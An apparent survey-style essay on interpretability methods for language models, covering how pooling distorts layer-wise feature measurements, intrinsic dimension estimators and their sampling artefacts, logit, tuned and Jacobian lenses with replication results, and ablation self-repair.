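Suppose a feature is equally active at layers 3 and 4 for one token and at layers 9 and 10 for another. The variance over layers is 0.25 for each token. The mean layers are 3.5 and 9.5, which have a variance of 9, so the pooled variance is 9.25. Only 2.7% of that comes from the spread across layers within each token, and the rest comes from the difference between the two tokens' means.

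The real figures are similar. Over 10 million tokens, the within-token part was roughly 1–10% of the pooled variance in eight models (five Pythia models, GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B). Pooling therefore made the variance about 10 to 100 times larger. The paper's abstract gives the upper end of this range, about two orders of magnitude. A layer curve for one of these features would often show a broad hump, even though the feature was active at a single layer for most individual tokens.

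The autoencoder could cause some of this. A feature that falls from 32nd to 33rd strongest counts as switched off, even if its strength has hardly changed. A model might also represent the same thing in different directions at different layers, and the autoencoder would then use different features for it. Lawson and colleagues tested the second possibility by first applying the tuned lens's translation step to each layer's vectors. The activity for single tokens became somewhat more spread out, but the overall result held.

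The study also shows how pooling can complicate a comparison between model sizes. The typical pooled variance of one feature, as a share of the variance over all features, ranged from 54% to 88% and broadly increased with model size. This increase could mean that features stay active over more layers in larger models, or that they stay active over the same number of layers but those layers vary more from token to token. When Lawson and colleagues counted the layers at which each feature was active for at least 0.1% of tokens, the share of layers did not rise with model size.

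### Estimating intrinsic dimension

Some measurements can't be made on a single token. Intrinsic dimension, for example, is a property of a whole set of vectors, so the choice of tokens can change the result.

Most estimators use the distances between neighbouring points. If a cloud evenly fills d dimensions, the number of points within a distance r of any given point grows in proportion to r^d. Doubling the distance doubles the number of points on a line, and multiplies it by four on a sheet. So if a point's 128th nearest neighbour is μ times as far away as its 64th, then μ^d is about 2, which gives

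d ≈ ln 2 / ln μ

A ratio of 1.41 gives a dimension of 2, and a ratio of 1.07 gives a dimension of about 10. The closer the ratio is to 1, the higher the estimated dimension.

The three common estimators differ in which neighbours they use. TwoNN uses only the first and second. The maximum likelihood estimator compares the distance to the k-th neighbour, Tₖ, with the distances to all the closer ones:

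d(x) = [ (1/(k−1)) Σᵢ ln(Tₖ / Tᵢ) ]⁻¹, with i running from 1 to k−1

It then averages over the points x. The third, GRIDE (generalised ratios intrinsic dimension estimator), takes the ratio of each point's distances to two neighbours, one twice as far down the list as the other, and fits one dimension to the ratios from all the points. The researcher sets the size of the neighbourhood by choosing how far down the list to go.

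### Nouns and prepositions

Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, used GRIDE to compare nouns with prepositions in Qwen3-8B. They cut each Wikipedia passage off at a noun or a preposition and recorded the vector at that last word. With 10,000 passages per class, nouns had a clearly higher dimension at nearly every layer, which seems reasonable because nouns cover a far wider range of meanings.

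But the noun sample contained more than 2,600 different words, and the preposition sample only about 43. When Osman and colleagues used 25 words from each class, with 400 passages per word, prepositions had the higher dimension instead.

The explanation is that vectors for the same word tend to cluster together, even in different contexts. Let N be the number of passages, n the number of different words, and m = N/n the number of passages per word. Let k be the farther of the two neighbours that GRIDE compares, so the nearer one is number k/2. Each vector has only m − 1 others with the same last word, which leaves three cases:

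- If k is less than m, both neighbours can belong to the same word. The estimate then describes how one word's vectors vary with context, which Osman and colleagues call the local regime.
- If k is at least m but k/2 is less than m, the nearer neighbour can belong to the same word but the farther one can't, so the estimate is a mixture.
- If k/2 is at least m, both neighbours must belong to other words. The estimate then describes how different words are arranged, which is the global regime.

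The change begins where k = m. Replacing m with N/k's counterpart, N/n, gives k = N/n, or

n = N/k

For N = 10,000 and k = 128, this is about 78 words, and the change is complete at twice that number, about 156. The fraction of neighbours that belong to other words must be at least 1 − (m−1)/k, or at least zero if this is negative. For k = 128, this gives the following values.

| Different words, n | Passages per word, m | Minimum share of neighbours from other words | Regime |
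|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 400 | 0% | Local |
| 50 | 200 | 0% | Local |
| 100 | 100 | 23% | Mixed |
| 250 | 40 | 70% | Global |
| 2,500 | 4 | 98% | Global |

In the first comparison, the nouns averaged about four passages per word, well inside the global regime. The prepositions averaged about 230, so most of their neighbourhoods were probably local, and the two curves were measuring different things. In the matched comparison, the neighbourhoods of both classes were local. That comparison suggests that a preposition's vector varies with context in more ways than a noun's does, but not that prepositions as a class are more varied than nouns.

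Osman and colleagues tested the formula on eleven sets of nouns, with between 1 and 10,000 different words, at six neighbourhood sizes. The formula has no adjustable parameters, yet it correctly predicted where the change came in all eight models, which had up to 12 billion parameters. The maximum likelihood estimator gave the same result, as did a sample that mixed several parts of speech. Adding more words lowered the estimated dimension in the local regime and raised it in the global regime, until the estimates levelled off.

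The transition point depends on the sample rather than the model, so a comparison across model sizes avoids this problem if the passages and k stay the same. But a researcher might use fewer passages for a large model to save storage. With 100 different words and k = 64, a sample of 10,000 passages is in the local regime and a sample of 2,000 is in the global regime. The two models would then seem to differ even if their vectors were arranged the same way.

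The mix of words can also change the shape of a single curve. In the middle layers, nearly all of a vector's closest neighbours shared its last word, but in the final layers of Qwen3-8B the share fell to 20–40% in the most varied samples. Samples near the transition therefore moved from the local regime towards the global one with depth, which produced a sharp second peak late in the network. Osman and colleagues consider this peak an artefact.

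### The case for an abstraction phase

In an earlier paper, *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) interpreted the main peak in intrinsic dimension more ambitiously. They proposed that it marks where a model first builds an abstract representation of the text's grammar and meaning. They found the peak in five models with 6.5 to 8 billion parameters. In most of them, it began around layer 6 or 7 of 32 and was largely over by layer 20. Baroni and Macocco worked on both studies.

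Cheng and colleagues took only the last token of each 20-token sequence, so a dominant first token can't explain their curves. They also have several kinds of evidence for their interpretation:

- The dimension stayed low throughout the network when they shuffled the words of the text.
- In Pythia, the peak grew during training.
- Probes for grammar and meaning reached their best accuracy, or close to it, within the peak, while probes for sentence length got worse.
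- Classifiers for film reviews and toxic comments also levelled off within the peak.

OPT-6.7B is a useful check because its peak comes much later, at about layers 17 to 23. Its probes for grammar and meaning also levelled off later, and it lost information about sentence length later. If the peak and the probe results were unrelated, there would be little reason for both to shift later in the same model.

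The shuffled text is also a good control for the problem that Osman and colleagues found, because shuffling keeps the frequency of each word, so the last words are about as varied as before. One weakness is that Cheng and colleagues chose the neighbourhood size separately for each combination of model and text, by looking for a range where the estimate was stable. For Llama-3-8B on a collection of novels, they used 32 for the original text and 128 for the shuffled text. (Their number refers to the nearer neighbour, so 32 corresponds to k = 64 in the formula above.) For OPT and Pythia on the same novels, they used the same size for both texts, and the peak was still higher for the original.

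The link to model quality is weaker. An earlier peak tended to accompany better next-word prediction, and the rank correlation between the peak's starting point and prediction error was 0.65. But the 15 data points come from five models on three collections of text, so they are not independent, and OPT alone could account for much of the correlation.

Cheng and Antonello (2024), in *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, used each layer's vectors to predict the brain responses of three people who each listened to 20 hours of podcasts. In four models, a layer's intrinsic dimension correlated with how well it predicted those responses, with correlations between 0.85 and 0.96. In Pythia-6.9B, both intrinsic dimension and prediction accuracy peaked at layer 13 at the end of training.

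These correlations are calculated across layers, as Robinson's were across states, and they compare raw curves with similar humps, so they are weak evidence on their own. Both peaks also moved to the same layer during training, which is stronger evidence. However, one alternative measure of dimension, based on how evenly the variance is spread over directions, had a correlation of −0.05 in Pythia-6.9B, so the result depends partly on the measure.

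Osman and colleagues found the central peak in both the local and the global regime, which suggests it is a real property of the models rather than an effect of vocabulary. They don't extend this conclusion to late peaks. Cheng and colleagues saw a second peak near the end of all five models but did not analyse it. Ordinary text mixes very common last words with rare ones, so some neighbourhoods are local and others global. This late peak may therefore be partly an artefact too.

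### Whether the true dimension can rise

Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, raise a more basic objection, which is that these estimators do not track the true dimension at all. Their proof concerns functions for which there is some fixed number L such that

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L ‖x − y‖

Such a function can stretch the distance between two points by a factor of at most L. It can bend or flatten a sheet, but it can't turn the sheet into a solid, so it can't raise the dimension. Most neural network layers satisfy this condition. Standard attention satisfies it only for inputs within a bounded region, and Schulte and Rügamer treat attention separately. The true dimension should therefore stay the same or fall from layer to layer, yet the estimates rise in the early layers of nearly every model tested.

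A language model with a finite vocabulary and a maximum text length has finitely many possible inputs, and so finitely many possible vectors at each layer. A finite set of points has dimension 0, so the true dimension of the set of vectors is 0 at every layer.

Schulte and Rügamer then investigated why the estimates rise, using 10,000 Wikipedia prompts in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. In the early layers, the last-token vectors of different prompts moved apart, and the distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts, which pushed their ratio towards 1. For example, if two neighbours are at distances 1.0 and 1.2, the ratio is 1.2 and the formula above gives a dimension of about 4. Adding 4 to both distances gives 5.0 and 5.2, a ratio of 1.04 and a dimension of about 18.

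The dimension estimates also closely followed the entropy of the vectors. This entropy rose in the early layers, unlike in the compression valley, because each cloud contained the last tokens of many prompts instead of all the tokens of one prompt. Schulte and Rügamer suggest that the dimension curves mostly reflect how widely the variance spreads over directions.

The proof rules out reading the peak literally as extra degrees of freedom, but the curves can still be useful. A circle drawn with separate dots also has dimension 0, yet an estimator that uses more than the nearest few dots will correctly show that they lie along a line. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the dimension depends on the scale, and their results on shuffled text and probes don't depend on the estimate being the true dimension.

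The peak supports the claim that the vectors of different prompts, taken together, spread over more directions in the middle layers than in earlier or later ones. The further claim that these layers form an abstraction phase relies on probe accuracies, which are also averages over many sentences. Cheng and colleagues call for experiments that remove layers or restrict their dimension, which would test whether the peak matters to the model's output. To find out whether individual sentences go through an abstraction phase, researchers would also have to follow them one at a time.

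## Getting token-level evidence when no viewer exists

A researcher needs values for single tokens to follow individual sentences, but studies of larger models often don't have them. The script may have saved only each layer's mean. If the model is closed, its developer provides text and perhaps some output probabilities, but not the residual stream. The viewer used for the small model may also not run on the larger one. For example, earlier logit-lens tools supported only older architectures, so *LogitLens4LLMs* (2025) adds code to read Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1.

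A researcher who can compute the mean can almost always store the per-token numbers behind it. Most scans reduce each vector to one number before averaging, so a million tokens in a model with 32 layers produce 32 million numbers, which take 128 MB at four bytes each. Storing the complete vectors takes far more space. If each vector is 4,096 wide, the same tokens produce 131 billion numbers, or about 262 GB at two bytes each.

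### What to save

The table gives sizes for the same 32-layer model, starting with the cheapest option.

| What to save | Size | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| A 20-bin histogram per layer for each of 10 token classes | 26 kB | Seeing whether tokens split into groups |
| Ten readouts per layer for 10,000 tokens | 26 MB | Reading trajectories as words |
| The measured value at every layer for a million tokens | 128 MB | Sorting trajectories by shape |
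| Complete vectors for 10,000 tokens | 2.6 GB | Trying a new measurement later |
| Complete vectors for a million tokens | 262 GB | The same, for rare patterns |

*LayerLens* (Rathi, 2026) shows how predictions for individual tokens develop using one number per token and layer, the correct next token's rank under the logit lens. Rathi recorded these ranks for 2,500 sentences, 500 of them from TinyStories, in Qwen3-0.6B and GPT-2. Storing the ranks of all 36,323 tokens across Qwen's 28 layers would take about 4 MB. Rathi then sorted the tokens by how their ranks changed across layers. About 17% rose steadily and reached the top 100 in the first half of the network, another 17% rose sharply only in the last quarter, and 66% stayed flat or moved up and down.

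Rathi also broke the results down by part of speech. In Qwen3-0.6B, conjunctions settled at layer 21.9 on average and proper nouns at layer 27.9. A token settles when its rank stays exactly the same for five layers in a row, so the run can start no later than layer 24. Tokens that never settle count as settling at layer 28, so an average of 27.9 means that almost no proper nouns settled. Reporting the share of tokens that settle and the average layer for those that do would be clearer. The measure also partly reflects how predictable a word is, because a word ranked 50,000th is unlikely to keep exactly that rank for five layers.

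### How many tokens to sample

If a pattern is present in a share p of all tokens, the chance that n random tokens include at least one example is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A sample of 59 tokens gives a 95% chance of seeing a pattern at least once if it is present in 5% of tokens. The same chance requires 299 tokens for a pattern present in 1%, and 2,995 for one present in 0.1%. If a researcher reads 59 trajectories and none of them jumps at the last layer, it is unlikely that more than 5% of tokens do.

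The formula assumes that the tokens are independent. Tokens from the same story are not, so taking one token from each of 59 stories is much better. One example is enough to show that a pattern exists but not to describe it. A sample of 10,000 tokens would contain about 500 examples of a 5% pattern and let you estimate its share to within about 0.4 percentage points.

Rare kinds of token need their own samples. If names make up 2% of tokens, a random sample of 10,000 tokens will include about 200 names, and a pattern present in 5% of names will appear about ten times. Drawing 1,000 names separately raises that to about 50. When combining the samples, the researcher has to weight each class by its actual frequency, or the overall mean will overrepresent names.

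In the table, the ten readouts are the ten highest-ranked words at each layer. Each takes eight bytes, four for the word's number in the vocabulary and four for its score. The correct next word is often outside the top ten in early layers, so its rank is also worth saving and adds only 1.3 MB. Choosing the tokens before the run and using the same words in every model also helps, because the trajectories can then be compared in pairs.

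### Tools that show single tokens

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) explains that the tuned lens has a translation step at each layer, trained to make the readout match the model's final output as closely as possible. This helps because the plain logit lens is biased towards some tokens, is unreliable in early layers, and fails entirely on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT.

A tutorial for the software, Tuned Lens' *Comparing prediction trajectories*, runs two versions of a verse through Pythia-160M, one beginning "One Ring to rule them all" and the other "One Model to rule them all". For each token and layer, the tool can plot the top word's probability, how spread out the prediction is, and how far it is from the correct word or the model's final output. It can also plot the difference between the two versions. The tutorial concludes from that plot that the model seems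 to have an induction head at layer 9. The plot shows where the predictions diverge, but identifying the component responsible would take attention patterns or an ablation.

The tool keeps a probability for every word in the vocabulary, for each token at each layer. With about 50,000 words and 12 layers, the verse's 28 tokens take about 67 MB, so for larger samples it makes sense to save only the ten most probable words at each position and layer.

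*LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) draws a graph of the attention links and MLP blocks that contributed most to a chosen prediction. Clicking on a link shows which head contributed most to it, and clicking on an MLP block lists its top neurons. The tool also applies the logit lens after every attention and MLP block, which gives two readouts per layer. In one example, it shows an MLP block in layer 10 of OPT-125m promoting numbers above 32 when the model completes the end year of a war that began in 1732.

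By default, the tool supports GPT-2, OPT and Llama-2, and Tufanov and colleagues tested it on models with up to 30 billion parameters. Users can add other models, but they have to write the connecting code themselves if the underlying library doesn't support the model. The logit lens's failures on OPT are a reason to be careful with the tool's readouts for that family.

### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Anthropic published a new lens. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. Unlike the logit lens, it first multiplies the vector by a matrix that approximates what the remaining layers do:

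p(t, ℓ) = softmax( W · LN( J(ℓ) · h(t, ℓ) ) )

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(t′, L) / ∂h(t, ℓ), over prompts, positions t, and positions t′ ≥ t

L is the last layer. Each entry of J(ℓ) gives the average change in one coordinate of a final-layer vector after a small change in one coordinate of the vector at layer ℓ. The average includes effects on later positions, so the lens shows words that the vector makes the model more likely to produce now or later. If J(ℓ) is the identity matrix, the formula is the logit lens.

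Suppose the vectors had only two numbers, and the remaining layers usually copied the first into the second. The logit lens would read the first number as if it already had its final meaning, while the J-lens would move it to the second position before reading it.

Gurnee and colleagues averaged over 1,000 text sequences of 128 tokens each. Each sequence needs one backward pass through the model for each of the vector's dimensions, which means 128 passes for a model with vectors 128 wide and 4,096 for one with vectors 4,096 wide. A computer can do many of these passes together. The finished lens is one square matrix per layer. At two bytes per number, the lens takes up about 1 GB of storage for the 32-layer model in the table and 131 kB for a four-layer story model with vectors 128 wide.

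The J-lens gives readouts for single tokens, but it is built from an average Jacobian. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) points out that this average need not resemble any of the individual Jacobians, and shows large differences between them in four open models. How strongly the lens responds to a direction depends on how large the direction's effect is and how consistent that effect is across later positions and contexts. If a direction makes "eat" more likely in half of all contexts and less likely by the same amount in the other half, its average effect is zero and the lens will not show it. The lens could also miss a mechanism that works only in stories about hungry characters, because of the same averaging.

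The viewer that Gurnee and colleagues built shows a table with one column per token position and one row per layer, and each cell contains the top-ranked word. Users can pin a word to see its full token trajectory, meaning its rank at every position and layer, including as a line over the layers. When Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the readouts included "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the answer.

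In roughly the first third of the model, the readouts are noisy and mostly impossible to interpret. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether the early layers lack this kind of content or the lens fails to read it. They also don't know how their findings change with model size. The viewer can show only single-token words, and it doesn't show how the words at a position relate to each other.

Neuronpedia's *Jacobian lens* is a web viewer for open models. It has ready-made lenses for 36 models, the largest a Llama with 70 billion parameters. Users can swap one concept for another inside the model and see how the output changes. Neuronpedia found that these swaps are easy to overdo in smaller models, which need changes at fewer layers.

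### The same token under different lenses

The layer at which a word appears depends on the lens. *J-Space* (2026) gives an example from the 34-layer Gemma-3-4B, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". "Spider" appears only after layer 26 under the logit lens, but "spiders" is the J-lens's top word from layer 22 to layer 24. A researcher who used the logit lens on a small model and the J-lens on a large one could mistake this difference between the lenses for an effect of model size.

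A tuned lens can make an answer appear before the model has computed it, because the lens is trained to predict the final answer as early as possible. In one of Gurnee and colleagues' prompts, Sonnet 4.5 has to identify Mars before it can answer "red". The J-lens shows "color", then "Mars", then "red", while the tuned lens shows "red" from 38% of the way through the model. In the first third of the model, nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens comes from a fixed term that doesn't depend on the input.

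*Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) compared the J-lens and the logit lens token by token in GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.6-35B. It gave each token a score called loudness under each lens. The two lenses' scores correlated at only 0.32 to 0.60, so the highest-scoring tokens often differed between them. Qwen's mean logit-lens curve was flat from layer 0 to layer 33, so its peak at layer 2 was not meaningful.

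Sometimes the choice of lens matters less. In an exploratory check on 100 prompts, *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) replaced the logit lens with a tuned lens and found little effect on its results. Running a second lens on a small sample takes little compute and can help show whether the choice matters in a given study.

### A test on GPT-2

Methods that work on one model can fail on another. *Steering off Course* (2025) tested a method that contrasts word probabilities from different layers to find factual answers, and found that models don't share the layer pattern the method relies on.

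In September 2026, an independent researcher tested whether the J-lens works on GPT-2. The main test used 60 new prompts and recorded where each lens ranked the word that the model predicted next. The logit lens ranked it higher at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. At the remaining layer, the two were practically tied, with ranks of 220 and 221. In the early layers of the small model, the J-lens typically ranked the word in the thousands, while the logit lens never ranked it lower than 43rd.

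A programming error is unlikely to be the cause. With a J(ℓ) that changes nothing, the code gave exactly the same output as the logit lens, and the gradients passed a numerical check. There are several other reasons for caution:

- The lens used only 30 text sequences at first, although increasing this to 150 made no real difference. On Sonnet 4.5, ten were enough for the J-lens to beat the other lenses at finding intermediate concepts.
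- GPT-2 dates from 2019, and the logit lens works unusually well on it.
- A lens can get good ranks by favouring common tokens such as commas. When the researcher kept only the largest 1% of the J-lens's weights, it came out ahead at 7 of 11 layers, but its top choices across all 60 prompts were just nine different filler tokens. Correcting both lenses for word frequency did not change which one did better.

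The choice of test matters more than any of these. On Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens was also worse than the logit lens at matching the model's next-word predictions through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues expected this because they designed the lens to show the concepts a model is working with. The main GPT-2 result therefore agrees with theirs.

A second test measured how well each lens predicted words up to five positions ahead. Its result is harder to explain away because the test should suit the J-lens, whose average includes later positions. The J-lens still did worse, by about 8 to 9 nats in the small model and 5 to 7 in the medium one. Even a 5-nat gap means giving the right word a probability about 150 times lower. However, this test also scores exact words rather than concepts.

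Leaving the first 32 positions out of the average improved the J-lens's typical rank in early layers from 8,320 to 408, though this was still much worse than the logit lens. The first token's massive activations are a plausible reason that leaving out these positions helped. Gurnee and colleagues saw no meaningful benefit from leaving out the first few tokens in Sonnet 4.5, so the setting is worth testing again on each new model.

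### Results on other open models

The J-lens has done better on newer models. *The Jacobian lens*, an online guide, tested it on an open model with 0.8 billion parameters, using prompts from Gurnee and colleagues. These prompts require an intermediate word that is in neither the input nor the output. The J-lens was better at finding this word in all six sets of prompts, scoring 0.781 against 0.432 on the set about typing errors.

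*JLence*, a reproduction on a laptop, measured how often each lens's top word matched the model's own prediction in two Qwen2.5 and two Gemma 2 models. In the middle layers, the logit lens matched at least as often as the J-lens in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but the J-lens matched more often in Qwen2.5-7B (10.7% against 2.7% at layer 19).

| Model | Test | Better lens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small (124M) | Rank of the model's next word | Logit lens, at 11 of 11 layers |
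| GPT-2 medium (355M) | Rank of the model's next word | Logit lens, at 22 of 23 layers |
| Open model (0.8B) | Finding intermediate words | J-lens, on six of six prompt sets |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Same top word as the model | Logit lens or a tie, in the middle layers |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Same top word as the model | J-lens, in the middle layers |
| Gemma-2-9B | Same top word as the model | J-lens in the middle, logit lens later |
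| Sonnet 4.5 | Finding intermediate words | J-lens, on six of six prompt sets |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Matching the full next-word prediction | Logit lens, through most of the network |

The rows differ in test and model family as well as size, so they don't show that the J-lens starts to work at around a billion parameters. Running the intermediate-word prompts on GPT-2 would help, if the comparison includes only prompts that GPT-2 answers correctly. The scores on those prompts also use a word's best rank at any layer, so they are a fair way to compare two lenses on one model, but not a four-layer model with a 32-layer one.

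*JLence* also includes a good example of what an average can miss. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, where the J-lens had no advantage on average, it ranked "Paris" near the top by layers 7 to 13 when given a prompt about the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is. The logit lens didn't do so until about layer 22.

*JLence* reproduced five of the six findings it tested. It did not reproduce the finding that removing the directions found by the J-lens harms reasoning much more than removing random ones. In Gemma-2-9B, removing the J-lens directions lowered reasoning scores by 35.6% and removing random ones lowered them by 31.8%, a difference too small to support the finding. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of responses that Anthropic invited, also includes a replication of some findings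 on an open model by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind.

A lens also has to match the exact checkpoint. *Silent Dissent* (2026) used Neuronpedia's lenses for Qwen and Llama, but fitted a new Gemma lens on 100 text sequences because Neuronpedia had fitted its Gemma lens on the base model, before instruction training. Before relying on any lens, a researcher should test it on prompts whose intermediate words are known, then swap or remove those words' directions to see whether the answer changes.

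### When only published averages exist

If the model is open and the paper lists its prompts, rerunning the model on a few hundred of them is usually the best option. The researcher can check that the new mean matches the published curve and then look at the individual trajectories. Some projects make a rerun unnecessary by publishing this data. For example, *jspace lenses*, by solarkyle, includes layer-by-layer values for each of 500 trivia questions in each model, along with the model's answer and whether it was correct. If the model is closed, a researcher may have to study an open one instead, but the trajectories are then evidence only about the open model.

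The mean alone limits how many tokens can have high or low values. If a measurement runs from 0 to 1 and has mean m, the share of tokens at or above a value a is at most m/a, and the share above a is at least (m − a)/(1 − a). If the correct word has a mean probability of 0.1 at layer 16, at most 20% of tokens can have reached 0.5 there. If the mean is 0.9, at least 80% must be above 0.5. Means near 0.5 are the least informative, because almost any share of tokens could be above 0.5.

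Published error bars can help show how much a score varies across tokens. If an error bar is a standard error over n independent tokens, multiplying it by √n gives the standard deviation. For example, if a score between 0 and 1 has a mean of 0.5 and a standard error of 0.005 over 10,000 tokens, its standard deviation is 0.5. This is the highest possible value, so half the tokens must be at 0 and half at 1. With a standard error of 0.001, the standard deviation is 0.1, and at least 75% of tokens must be between 0.3 and 0.7. This doesn't work if the error bars show variation between prompts, seeds or models, so the researcher first has to check what they measure.

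## What it takes to get from a layer curve to a mechanism

Token trajectories might show that at layer 20 of a 32-layer model, "eat" becomes the top prediction for the sentence about Jack, but they don't show which components made it the top prediction. A mechanism is a causal account of which components compute what, from which inputs, to produce a behaviour. Finding one takes experiments that change the model's internal states and measure the effect on the answer. The table lists the main kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest.

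| Evidence | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Information is readable at a layer | A probe detects Jack's hunger in the vector at "to" | Whether later layers use it |
| Removing a component hurts | Skipping layer 18 makes "eat" less likely | What the component does, and how much of the loss other layers made up |
| Restoring one state repairs the answer | Copying one vector from an intact run brings "eat" back | How the model computed that state, and what reads it |
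| A small circuit works with everything else corrupted | A dozen components still favour "eat" | What each part does, and whether the model has other routes |
| The account predicts new cases | The researcher correctly predicts which word will replace "eat" in a new story | Cases unlike the ones tested |

### Information the model may not use

A probe is trained to find any direction in the vectors that separates the labels, whether or not later layers use that direction. Suppose a vector has two numbers, the second of which records whether Jack is hungry, and every later layer multiplies that number by zero. The probe would score 100% on information that has no effect on the output. Comparisons with shuffled labels and untrained models can show that a probe has found something the model learned, but they can't show that later layers use it. Tigges and colleagues mention this weakness as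 one reason to study circuits instead.

Information can also be short-lived. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream, using about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, the two additions partly opposed each other, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If both additions have the same length, the second layer cancels about a fifth of what the first added. A feature that a probe reads at layer 12 may therefore be partly gone at layer 13.

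This average also combines two groups, since most similarities were near −0.2 but a smaller cluster was near +0.1. In Llama 3.1 8B, a line break went through an average of 12.4 such corrections across the network, compared with 7.6 for the word "sustainability". GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models showed no such pattern, so a researcher who moves from GPT-2 to Llama may see a difference that has nothing to do with size.

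### Self-repair after an ablation

Ablating a component measures its total effect on the output. The component's direct effect is only what its own output adds to the correct answer's logit, which is the token's score before softmax. The total effect should usually be larger, because ablation also removes the component's output from what later layers receive.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they disrupted one layer of a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, later layers partly compensated in most cases. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced one layer's output with its output on other prompts. In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the answer. Late MLP blocks, which normally reduce the leading answer's logit, also reduced it less. In the middle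 layers, these changes together made up for about 70% of the drop in the logit.

This is called self-repair. Because of it, a low point in an ablation curve may mark a layer that does important work but has a backup. The same may be true of the robust middle layers that Lad and colleagues found by deleting layers.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it for single attention heads on ordinary text:

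self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the right word's logit, and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair on average. But the amount varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes removing a helpful head made the right word more likely. Rushing and Nanda concluded that averaging hid a lot of important detail and that self-repair probably had no single explanation.

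Some of the repair involves no other component at all. The final normalisation divides the last vector by a number S that grows with the vector's length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, which gives a smaller divisor S′ and enlarges everything that remains:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

With an original logit of 10, a ratio S/S′ of 1.02 and a lost direct effect of 0.5, the logit changes by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31. Nearly 40% of the loss seems to have been repaired, although no other head or MLP block changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation could account for about 30% of self-repair. The effect was particularly strong when they replaced a head's output with zeros rather than with its output on another text.

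Self-repair also depends on model size, which seriously complicates comparing ablation curves. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) studied the heads that retrieve the right name in sentences about John and Mary in six Pythia models. To compare the models fairly, they estimated what would happen in each one if the removed heads had been contributing exactly 0.5 logits.

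| Model | Direct contribution removed | Restored by the rest of the network | Loss at the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.50 | 0.55 | −0.05 (a slight gain) |
| Pythia-12B | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.38 |

Copy-suppression heads account for much of the difference between the two models' ablation scans, which alone would suggest that the retrieval heads do nothing in the small model and matter a lot in the large one. Copy-suppression heads lower the score of the name the model is about to predict. They normally subtract about 1.1 logits from the right name's lead in Pythia-410M but only 0.2 in Pythia-12B. When the retrieval heads are removed, there is less to suppress, so the small model regains much more of that lead. Gupta and colleagues found the same trend in OPT models.

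Suppression may also change the shape of a logit-lens curve. In the four smaller Pythia models, the correct name's average lead rose above its final value and then fell, while in the 6.9B and 12B models it was highest at the output. Gupta and colleagues suggest that smaller models rely more on suppression to correct an overshoot, but they haven't tested this with an intervention.

A researcher can find backup heads by removing the main heads first and then testing the others. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) did this in GPT-2 small, which has eight known backup heads for the name task. Ablating heads one at a time distinguished the backups from other heads with a score of 0.60, where 0.5 is chance. Measuring how much each head's importance grew after removing the main heads raised the score to 0.94.

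### Whether deeper models use their extra layers for new steps

Self-repair hides damage from anyone who looks only at the output. Csordás and colleagues also looked inside the network. When they skipped a layer of Llama 3.1 70B, they measured how much each later layer's contribution changed:

‖c(ℓ) − c′(ℓ)‖ / ‖c(ℓ)‖

Here c(ℓ) is what layer ℓ normally adds to the residual stream, and c′(ℓ) is what it adds after the skip. If a layer compensates for the skip, c′(ℓ) differs from c(ℓ), even if the final answer stays the same.

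Layers in the second half hardly affected later tokens but still mattered for the token being predicted at the current position. Csordás and colleagues infer that the second half mostly refines the current prediction instead of producing intermediate results for later use.

They then asked whether harder problems use deeper layers. If a model solves a problem by combining intermediate results, one layer after another, a problem with more steps should need more layers. They summarised how much each layer mattered in a depth score:

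d = Σ ℓ · e(ℓ) / Σ e(ℓ)

Here e(ℓ) is the effect of skipping layer ℓ. If four layers have effects of 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0, the depth score is 1.5. They calculated the score on 20 problems at each difficulty level of a maths benchmark and 20 multi-step factual questions for each number of steps. The score didn't rise with difficulty or the number of steps in either the Llama 3.1 or the Qwen 3 models they tested.

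Another experiment replaced one token's vector at one layer with an average, uninformative vector. If a model worked through a sum step by step, the numbers for the later steps should stay important until deeper layers. But in Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, all the numbers in an arithmetic example mattered until about the middle of the network.

Layers of Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 14B match closely at equal relative depth, which also suggests that the larger model doesn't use a new kind of computation. If it did, its vectors should be hard to predict from the smaller model's. This evidence is weaker, because a small new component in a large vector would barely affect the prediction error.

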